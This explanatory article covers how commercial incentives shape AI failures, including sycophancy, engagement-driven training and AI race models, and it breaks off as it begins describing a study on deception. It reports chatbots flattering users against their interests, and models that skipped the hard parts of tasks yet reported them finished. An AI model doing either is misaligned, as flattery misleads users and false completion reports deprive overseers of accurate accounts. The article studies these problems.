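# Commercial incentives as a structural cause of AI failures

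## Where an AI failure can come from

AI companies sometimes release models with faults they know how to fix. One explanation is that the behaviour behind a fault may also bring in users, revenue or good test scores, which the company could lose by removing it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how much this explains and whether such faults are deep or shallow problems.

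Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests. In an example from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a person tells a chatbot that they will quit their job tomorrow with no plan for what comes after, and the chatbot answers that this "sounds like the right call". The study is by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives, and found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy can also have consequences outside the conversation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whose confidence in a project rested on the chatbot's flattery.

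Agreeing with a user is not in itself a fault, since some plans are good. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) further distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim although it answers a neutral version of the question correctly, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user directly. The reply about the job endorses a decision, so it is closer to the broader Meta definition than to a plain factual error.

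An AI failure, such as a chatbot's flattering reply, can come from the learning algorithm, the developer, the market, or all three. The learning algorithm adjusts a model to score better on a training target. The developer's staff choose that target, the data, the tests and the release date. In the market, customers, investors and rival companies make some of those choices more profitable than others.

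### How a chatbot is made

A developer begins with pretraining, in which it trains a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Company staff choose the text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. The developer starts teaching it to do so with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. People write some of these answers and existing models write others, and the company again chooses which to use.

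Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's preferences. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. The reward model scores each answer, and the further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely a rater is to pick it.

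Human preference is rarely the only thing a company rewards in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company weighs when it rewards an answer, including whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights affect how the finished model behaves. Raters and users supply judgements, but the company decides whose judgements to use and how much they count.

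The training algorithm makes answers that the reward model scores higher more likely relative to those it scores lower. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of it, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the model praises the bad plan half the time and questions it the other half, the reward model scores praise one point higher, and β is 1. Praise becomes about 2.7 times as likely as questioning, and its share rises from 50% to 73%. If the reward model had scored questioning one point higher, the same procedure would have cut praise to 27%.

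Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, across the answers the model already gives, with the exponential weight e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. For sycophancy under weak optimisation, this reduces to whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had signalled a wrong belief, and agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Optimisation enlarged a bias already in the reward, and it reduced sycophancy where the reward favoured correction.

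A faulty score in training or testing can also lead to reward hacking, which *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes as exploiting loopholes to earn high rewards while failing at the intended task. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives an example from work with Anthropic's models, which often skipped the harder parts of large, loosely specified jobs and then reported the jobs as finished. The essay attributes this mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check work during training.

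Once a candidate model exists, the developer evaluates it. In May 2025, OpenAI said this meant automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety tests that could block a launch. The company decides which faults to test for and which tests can stop a release.

In the A/B test that follows, the developer gives a small, randomly chosen group of users the new version, leaves another group on the old one, and compares what they do. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A/B tests can measure engagement, meaning use of a product as measured by time spent, return visits or daily active users, for example. Engagement is appealing largely because it is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether people are better off. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*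 (2026) makes this criticism of recommender systems, where clicks, likes and viewing time are used as proxies for what people value.

Someone at the company then decides whether to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Companies can also keep changing a model after its release. OpenAI had issued five major updates to the same model, GPT-4o, in about a year, each with new training after the pretraining stage. Each update can change the data, the weights or the tests, and so can remove a fault or bring it back.

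### Tracing the praise back

Recent work traces a good part of sycophancy to training stages before RLHF. Many researchers have blamed RLHF itself, reasoning that people like agreement and so teach models to agree. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using copies their makers had published from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

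Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved copies of models from 30 training histories and reached a compatible result. They wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's side of a conversation, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict than after a neutral remark. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, that difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers introduced data containing instructions and answers. In most of the histories, models already yielded to disagreement before fine-tuning and preference training, which then increased or decreased the tendency.

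These findings fit the proof by Shapira and colleagues better than they first seem to. If preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy depending on the reward, we would expect a mixed record across models. However, Yang and colleagues point out that larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data, so that data may already reflect human preferences. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment on the commercial models, because the developers do not publish the intermediate copies. The studies do support shifting attention from the raters to the developer, who selects the data at every stage.

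The market's role in an AI failure is harder to observe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that flattery raised people's trust in a model. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust*, participants could not tell the flattering version from the balanced one, and said they were more likely to return to the flattering one for advice. A company that depends on return visits therefore has a reason to hesitate before removing flattery. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes the conflict of interest as greatest when a developer trains on engagement measures tied to retention or revenue.

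*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's accuracy, on average, on questions with a right answer. It also found little sign that market forces or users' own choices push towards more distorting sycophancy. Users saying they would return is also weaker evidence than users actually returning. Flattery could plausibly increase revenue, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

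### Training artifacts and structural failures

Alignment researchers usually sort failures by what it would take to fix them. A training artifact comes from a particular choice of data, reward or setup, and a different choice would remove it. A structural failure tends to return after individual fixes because its cause remains. Most technical writing attributes structural failures to the learning algorithm or the kind of signal it learns from.

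OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a very clear artifact. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had scored answers with creature words above comparable answers without them. The habit then spread to other personalities. OpenAI suspects this happened partly because developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality, deleted the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the artifact persisted in that model and the company had to suppress it with a written instruction.

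*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) calls sycophancy "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on positive preferences. The paper argues that a rater who picks the better of two answers reduces a complicated judgement to one bit. Because agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality, that bit reflects both, and more comparisons of the same kind will not separate them.

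The Meta data make this claim look too strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, whose developers had recruited raters across five countries to capture diverse values. On false moral or interpersonal claims, raters in the third collection slightly favored the less agreeable answer. If the bias depends this much on the raters and their instructions, a developer can change it without giving up comparisons.

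The classification matters to anyone trying to estimate how hard alignment will be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, argues that alignment is at the steam-engine end if all that remains is to train away faults that people can easily detect. But Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because developers have yet to face the hard version of the problem, which is overseeing systems smarter than the people who check them. On this view, a failure that disappears when developers change the data or reward is modest good news, and one that survives every such change would be bad news. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, Hubinger writes, "We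 could still fail".

By the usual test, the chatbot's flattery in the job example looks like an artifact. Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that drew flattering answers from Claude and built practice conversations from them. The rate of flattering answers in relationship guidance fell by half from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, though the company does not credit the new data alone, because much else changed between the two models. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. They call reducing sycophancy "relatively straightforward" for a developer with a reliable detector of agreement, but such a detector is difficult to build because a model can agree through hints and omissions.

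Suppose a developer fixes a model that flatters its users. Some months later, the developer's staff give users' ratings more weight, or choose between two candidate models by how often people come back, and the flattery returns. They remove it, and a later update brings it back by another route. Each time, the failure is an artifact, because a particular choice caused it and a different choice would have prevented it. It is also structural, because the developer still has a reason to make such choices, so the flattery keeps returning after individual fixes. The learning algorithm has worked the same way throughout. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI laboratories, which adopt preference-based training under commercial pressure and then treat the sycophancy it produces as a defect.

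Whether a failure like that is structural depends on whether a company or a market can count as the cause that stays in place. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a structural question about governance that requires asking for whom a system is aligned and at what cost. Others may prefer to keep the word "structural" for properties of learning methods, where it bears directly on technical difficulty. The choice affects the debate between alignment optimists and pessimists, since optimists can cite the fix as evidence and pessimists can cite the relapse. It is unclear whether either is evidence of how hard alignment is, or only of how companies behave when they know what to do.

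## Why a company may drop a fix it knows how to make

Most fixes cost a company something. A less flattering chatbot may lose users, and a longer safety test delays the revenue from a new model. The fix also prevents harm, but much of that harm would have fallen on people outside the company. Conscience aside, a company has a reason to keep the fix only if

*sH + R > C*

where *H* is the harm the fix prevents, *s* is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for, *R* is the value of the reputation it gains, and *C* is the revenue it loses.

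Suppose a company knows how to make a fix that would cost it $100 million a year in revenue and prevent $400 million of harm a year, and that its reputation isn't affected either way. If the company expects to pay for 10% of the harm, through lawsuits for instance, the fix saves it only $40 million, so it drops the fix. If it expects to pay for 30%, the fix saves it $120 million, so it keeps the fix. The company breaks even if it expects to pay for 25%.

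The harm that the company doesn't pay for is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. At a 10% share, $360 million of the harm is external. The fix prevents more harm than it costs in revenue, so society would gain from it at either share, but the company counts only the harm it pays for.

If rivals adopt the same fix, users who dislike it have fewer places to go, and the company's loss might fall from $100 million to $25 million. The company would then keep the fix even at a 10% share, because $40 million is more than $25 million. The other $75 million is revenue that would have moved to rivals, so the industry as a whole would not have lost it.

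If every company in the market faces these numbers, two outcomes are stable. Either all of them keep the fix, or none does because none wants to go first. Each would be $15 million a year better off if they all kept it. But that outcome is stable only if a company that dropped the fix alone could not gain more than $15 million a year by attracting its rivals' users. If it could, it would drop the fix, and the others would have a reason to follow. Much of the theory of AI races is about which of these situations developers are in.

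For flattery, the experiments described earlier don't tell us how large *C* is.

### Growth and safety inside one company

The discussion so far has assumed that a company acts like one person who knows both the gains and the losses from a fix. In practice, its staff make the decisions, and their managers reward them for what the managers can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well.

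An employee has limited time and attention, so more effort on one task usually means less on another. If only one task is measured and earns a bonus, the employee does more of it and less of the unmeasured one, even if the employer wants both. In a talk that MIT Sloan reported, Holmstrom said, as an example, that teachers whose salaries depend on test scores might spend too little time teaching skills such as creativity.

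The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on this research explains that an employer's best remedy may be to offer weak incentives overall. This can hold even when the available measure is accurate and staff respond strongly to bonuses, because a strong response also draws more effort away from the unmeasured task. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another remedy, which is to split the job. For example, one teacher gets a bonus for mathematics scores, and another gets a salary for the work that is harder to measure.

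A chatbot company can measure growth more easily than safety. Managers can look up daily active users the next morning, while the result of safety work is harm that did not happen, spread over people who might never have complained. If a product manager is responsible for both and the company pays a bonus for growth, the manager has a reason to spend the week on the feature that brings users back rather than on safety work.

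In the earlier example, the same manager might drop the fix even at a 30% share, although keeping it would be worth $20 million a year to the company. The $100 million loss appears in this year's revenue, while the $120 million saving comes mostly from lawsuits that nobody files. This differs from an externality because the company's own shareholders lose too. Making the company liable for more of the harm would not be enough if the person deciding still got no credit for preventing it.

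Splitting the job between a growth team and a safety team helps both goals get effort, but the teams still share engineers, computer chips, and one product with one release date. Somebody has to settle their disagreements, and that person's own pay creates the same problem one level up. This application to AI is an inference from a general theory of employment. We can use it to form expectations about companies that reward people in this way, but we'd need to look at actual pay and promotion rules to know which companies those are.

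### More teams and more information

Models of AI races use similar reasoning with a larger prize. The gain from being first to build a very powerful AI takes the place of revenue, and any precaution that slows a developer down takes the place of the fix. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016).

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first such AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

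A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

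Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and it values its own win *se* more than a rival's. But it also runs an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s = μ/(en)*. If *μ/(en)* is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety. A high *μ* raises it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by reducing safety.

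Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

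More information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, and it takes very few when that lead is small. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't make either adjustment.

Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *μ* = 10, for example, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When enmity and *μ* are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

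In this model, reducing enmity always reduces the risk, and teams can reduce enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If teams pledge half the prize and value the donated half as much as profit they keep, effective enmity halves. With two teams and public capabilities, that lowers the risk from the 42% in the table to 23%. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have the most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, and they suggest that it take effect only once every competitor has signed.

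### Why a firm might race towards an outcome it expects to be bad

Armstrong's teams can always choose more safety, but doing so lowers their score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, if the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe.

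The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Asked why they would still race, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "Because other firms are racing." In another invented example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to its rival, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 1,000, whoever causes it. The winner can expect 80 − 200 = −120, and the loser −200. Both would do better if nobody built AGI, but a firm that is sure its rival will go ahead prefers −120 to −200.

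However, if a company convincingly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI company may have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company removes the fear of losing ground to rivals, just as the cost of the fix fell from $100 million to $25 million when rivals adopted it too.

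In this model, limiting computing power does not always reduce danger. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they increase danger only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. Below that size they reduce danger, which may be because developers have enough resources for safety as well as speed.

### The prize and the shared hazard

A developer in these races wants to take the prize from its rivals, and it ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures these two forces separately in a model with three AI labs. The first corresponds roughly to the $75 million of business that could move to rivals, and the second to the 90% of harm that the company did not pay for.

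Each of the three labs in Gan's model chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the labs exposed to a possible catastrophe for longer at each level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

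The labs also compete for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it, though not certain to, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, roughly the monthly chances of catastrophe added together. If one rule sets the pace for all the labs, delay costs them only the wait for their profits, and they accept the month if it cuts the hazard by *r*, or 0.25 percentage points. A lab that is racing accepts it only if the cut reaches

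*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term is 0.75 points. It is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term, which comes from the contest, is 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore turns down a month's delay unless the benefit is 33 times what the labs would require as a group.

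The table shows what follows for the pace of development.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

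The share of the risk that comes from the contest depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes, which are the contest itself and each lab's failure to count all the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds needs only a third as much reward to justify the same speed.

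One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. When a single lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either, because each could gain by speeding up again. This result is less hopeful than the account by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although rivals slow down in both. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what they already have.

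Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits and internal controls but leaves each company free to choose its speed. In the model, it does not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from arriving earlier. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset some of the reduction by using the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

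Gan finds that one other arrangement, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings, would slow the labs to the pace set by a common rule. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would increase a danger that the lab fully shared. This is more a benchmark than a proposal, because real publication is delayed and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign competitors.

### What Gan assumes

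The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk to about 40%. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and that the prize makes up half of what they have at stake. Gan set *κ*, the strength of the contest, to the value that makes racing labs choose that 50%. So the model cannot be evidence that labs race this fast, but it calculates what would have to be true if they did, and how much slower they would go under a common rule.

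This procedure fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes 50% a stable choice. Labs in the model still race, however. If Gan keeps *κ* at its original value and shortens the takeoff period to 12 or 9 months, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability, the most the model allows.

The procedure also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because labs would then go faster than the assumed pace even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave lower median estimates, of 5 to 10%, but argues that the estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that also covers slower paths. In Gan's cautious case of 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average over the two orders, compared with 65% in the main case, and the hazard that labs ignore becomes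 the larger cause.

The decomposition is therefore fragile, but the direction of the result is less fragile, since common rules slow the labs in every case Gan reports. However, the model includes only the labs' own losses from a catastrophe, not everyone else's, so even the common rule is only what would suit the labs. It also omits customers' gains from faster progress. A government that counted both might choose a different pace.

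### Whether racing is in a developer's own interest

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not make everyone stop if the catastrophe hits all competitors equally. If the loss from catastrophe in the invented example above rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the winner expects −1,920 and the loser −2,000. Winning is still better by 80, as before, because the loss from catastrophe is the same for both. Tan concludes that greater danger widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss. As remedies, Tan proposes sharing the prize and making the developer liable for the damage, so that competitors no longer bear the same loss.

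The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. If the rival would stop when the firm stops, the firm chooses between −1,920 and 0, and a larger catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to stop. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), using an earlier model, found stable cooperation when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the competitors in that model have not yet started racing and Tan's have.

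*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms can respond to each other by changing speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, each moment carries some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

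In the simplest case, in which the hazard takes one constant value *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety, two level firms do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the two firms get by racing together. If profits would grow 10% a year at full speed with no safety limit, and safety advances at 40% of full speed, both firms are better off pacing once the hazard reaches 6% a year.

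A joint benefit from restraint isn't enough to sustain it, because each firm might still want to race while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with lasting restraint and find that only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low. At a middling hazard, either can last, as in the example of the companies that all keep a fix or all drop it. At a high hazard, only restraint is an equilibrium. Danger deters these firms because a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond.

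When firms can respond to one another, information about rivals' capabilities also makes restraint easier to sustain, because it helps them notice when a rival abandons it. If each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect because the teams in their model choose their safety level once, so they use information only to decide how many precautions to give up. Real developers release many models over several years, so their situation seems closer to one in which firms can respond to one another.

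Whether a company stops may also depend on whether it trusts its rivals to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The paper models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends that way. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

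In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They write mainly about states, starting with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which makes it no better than mutual restraint, because a small lead may not bring lasting dominance and rivals can steal or copy models.

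These payoffs support a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. A side still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing when its opponent races, and it loses nothing by racing when its opponent doesn't. The authors decline to say what a side should do if its opponent is certain to race. They rely on the claims that an opponent is less likely to race if the side holds back, and that states can encourage restraint through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. As in the other models, the conclusion depends on how rivals respond when a side holds back.

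### What needs observation

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and comparing models can show which assumption makes their conclusions differ. Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether danger deters a race, largely because they assume different responses from rivals. We cannot use algebra to determine how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would respond to one another.

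*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people respond in a race. In pairs, 338 participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

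The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In analyses the researchers had not registered in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead.

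These later findings fit the idea that competitors respond to each other more than to the size of the danger, but they need a new test because the researchers looked for them after the original predictions failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, so we can learn little from the experiment about a hazard that everyone shares. They were individuals in a short game, without the shareholders, staff and customers of an AI company. To apply the models to real developers, we would need to know how many users leave after a fix, how much of the harm a company pays for, and whether it shortens its tests when a rival is about to release a model.

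## How user approval becomes a training target

A company cannot train a chatbot on revenue, because training needs a score for each answer and revenue depends on thousands of them. Developers therefore look for a signal that appears soon after an answer and tends to rise with revenue, such as a thumbs-up or another message from the user. They can train a model to get more of these responses, or build several versions and release the one that gets the most. Either practice can make a chatbot more flattering, so a developer that stops training on users' ratings can still have this problem if it uses them to choose which version to release.

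### Training on the signal

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes both practices at Meta, in a product that lets people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025, with the stated goal of increasing engagement.

After the public launch, Meta began each round with logs of user behavior, such as whether a user sent another message within ten minutes of an answer or gave it a thumbs-up. It then trained models to predict these reactions from the conversation and the answer. Such a model can estimate the chance of a thumbs-up even for an answer that no user has seen. Annotators also compared pairs of answers and picked the more engaging one, and Meta trained a reward model on their picks.

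Next, Meta had its chat models write several answers to each of many real prompts. For each prompt, it kept the highest-scoring answer if the score passed a threshold. It then trained the next version to imitate these answers, a technique called rejection sampling, and applied reinforcement learning with the reward model. Users' reactions to the released version supplied the data for the next round.

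This process can produce flattery even if nobody intends it. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learned to give higher scores to such pleasantries, which the researchers compare to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tended not to rate clarifying questions, so the model gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions that might have led to better answers. Meta decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, but still used them to help rank answers for rejection sampling.

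*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more direct use of reactions, in which developers trained a model to predict "Love Reactions" and used its predictions as a main training reward. They chose these reactions because they correlated with whether users kept coming back. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual reaction rates had a correlation of 0.95. The paper recommends using the predicted score to approve changes only alongside checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because the score by itself mainly captures a positive tone.

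### Selecting releases by the signal

Meta also ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It compared the versions on breadth (roughly how regularly the average user engaged during the week) and depth (how much people engaged if they did so at all). Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch improved on the version they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta used A/B tests to choose between training methods too, and switched reinforcement learning algorithms after the new one raised breadth by 1.5%.

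Choosing which version to release can increase flattery even if no rating enters the training data. Suppose a developer has eight candidate versions that differ in flattery by accident, and releases the one with the most return visits. If flattery and return visits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the released version will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in return visits and 0.3 × 1.42 = 0.43 standard deviations above the mean in flattery. With only two candidates, the shift in flattery would be 0.17. If each new batch of candidates varies around the last release, the shifts add up.

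Selecting model versions by engagement can also remove faults. Meta's reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, far more than usual, but in the A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed. Version 12 also used many more emojis. Meta concluded that it had optimised too hard against the reward model, capped such win rates at 65%, and reduced the emojis. Over the whole project, needless refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%.

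Wanting engagement gives a company a reason to fix needless refusals, which users dislike, but no reason to fix flattery that they enjoy. In an A/B test of engagement, that flattery would show up as an improvement. Meta's list of the main qualities it tracked includes positive sentiment and preachiness, but not sycophancy.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on an audience's approval makes a model deceptive. The title comes from an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For every task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

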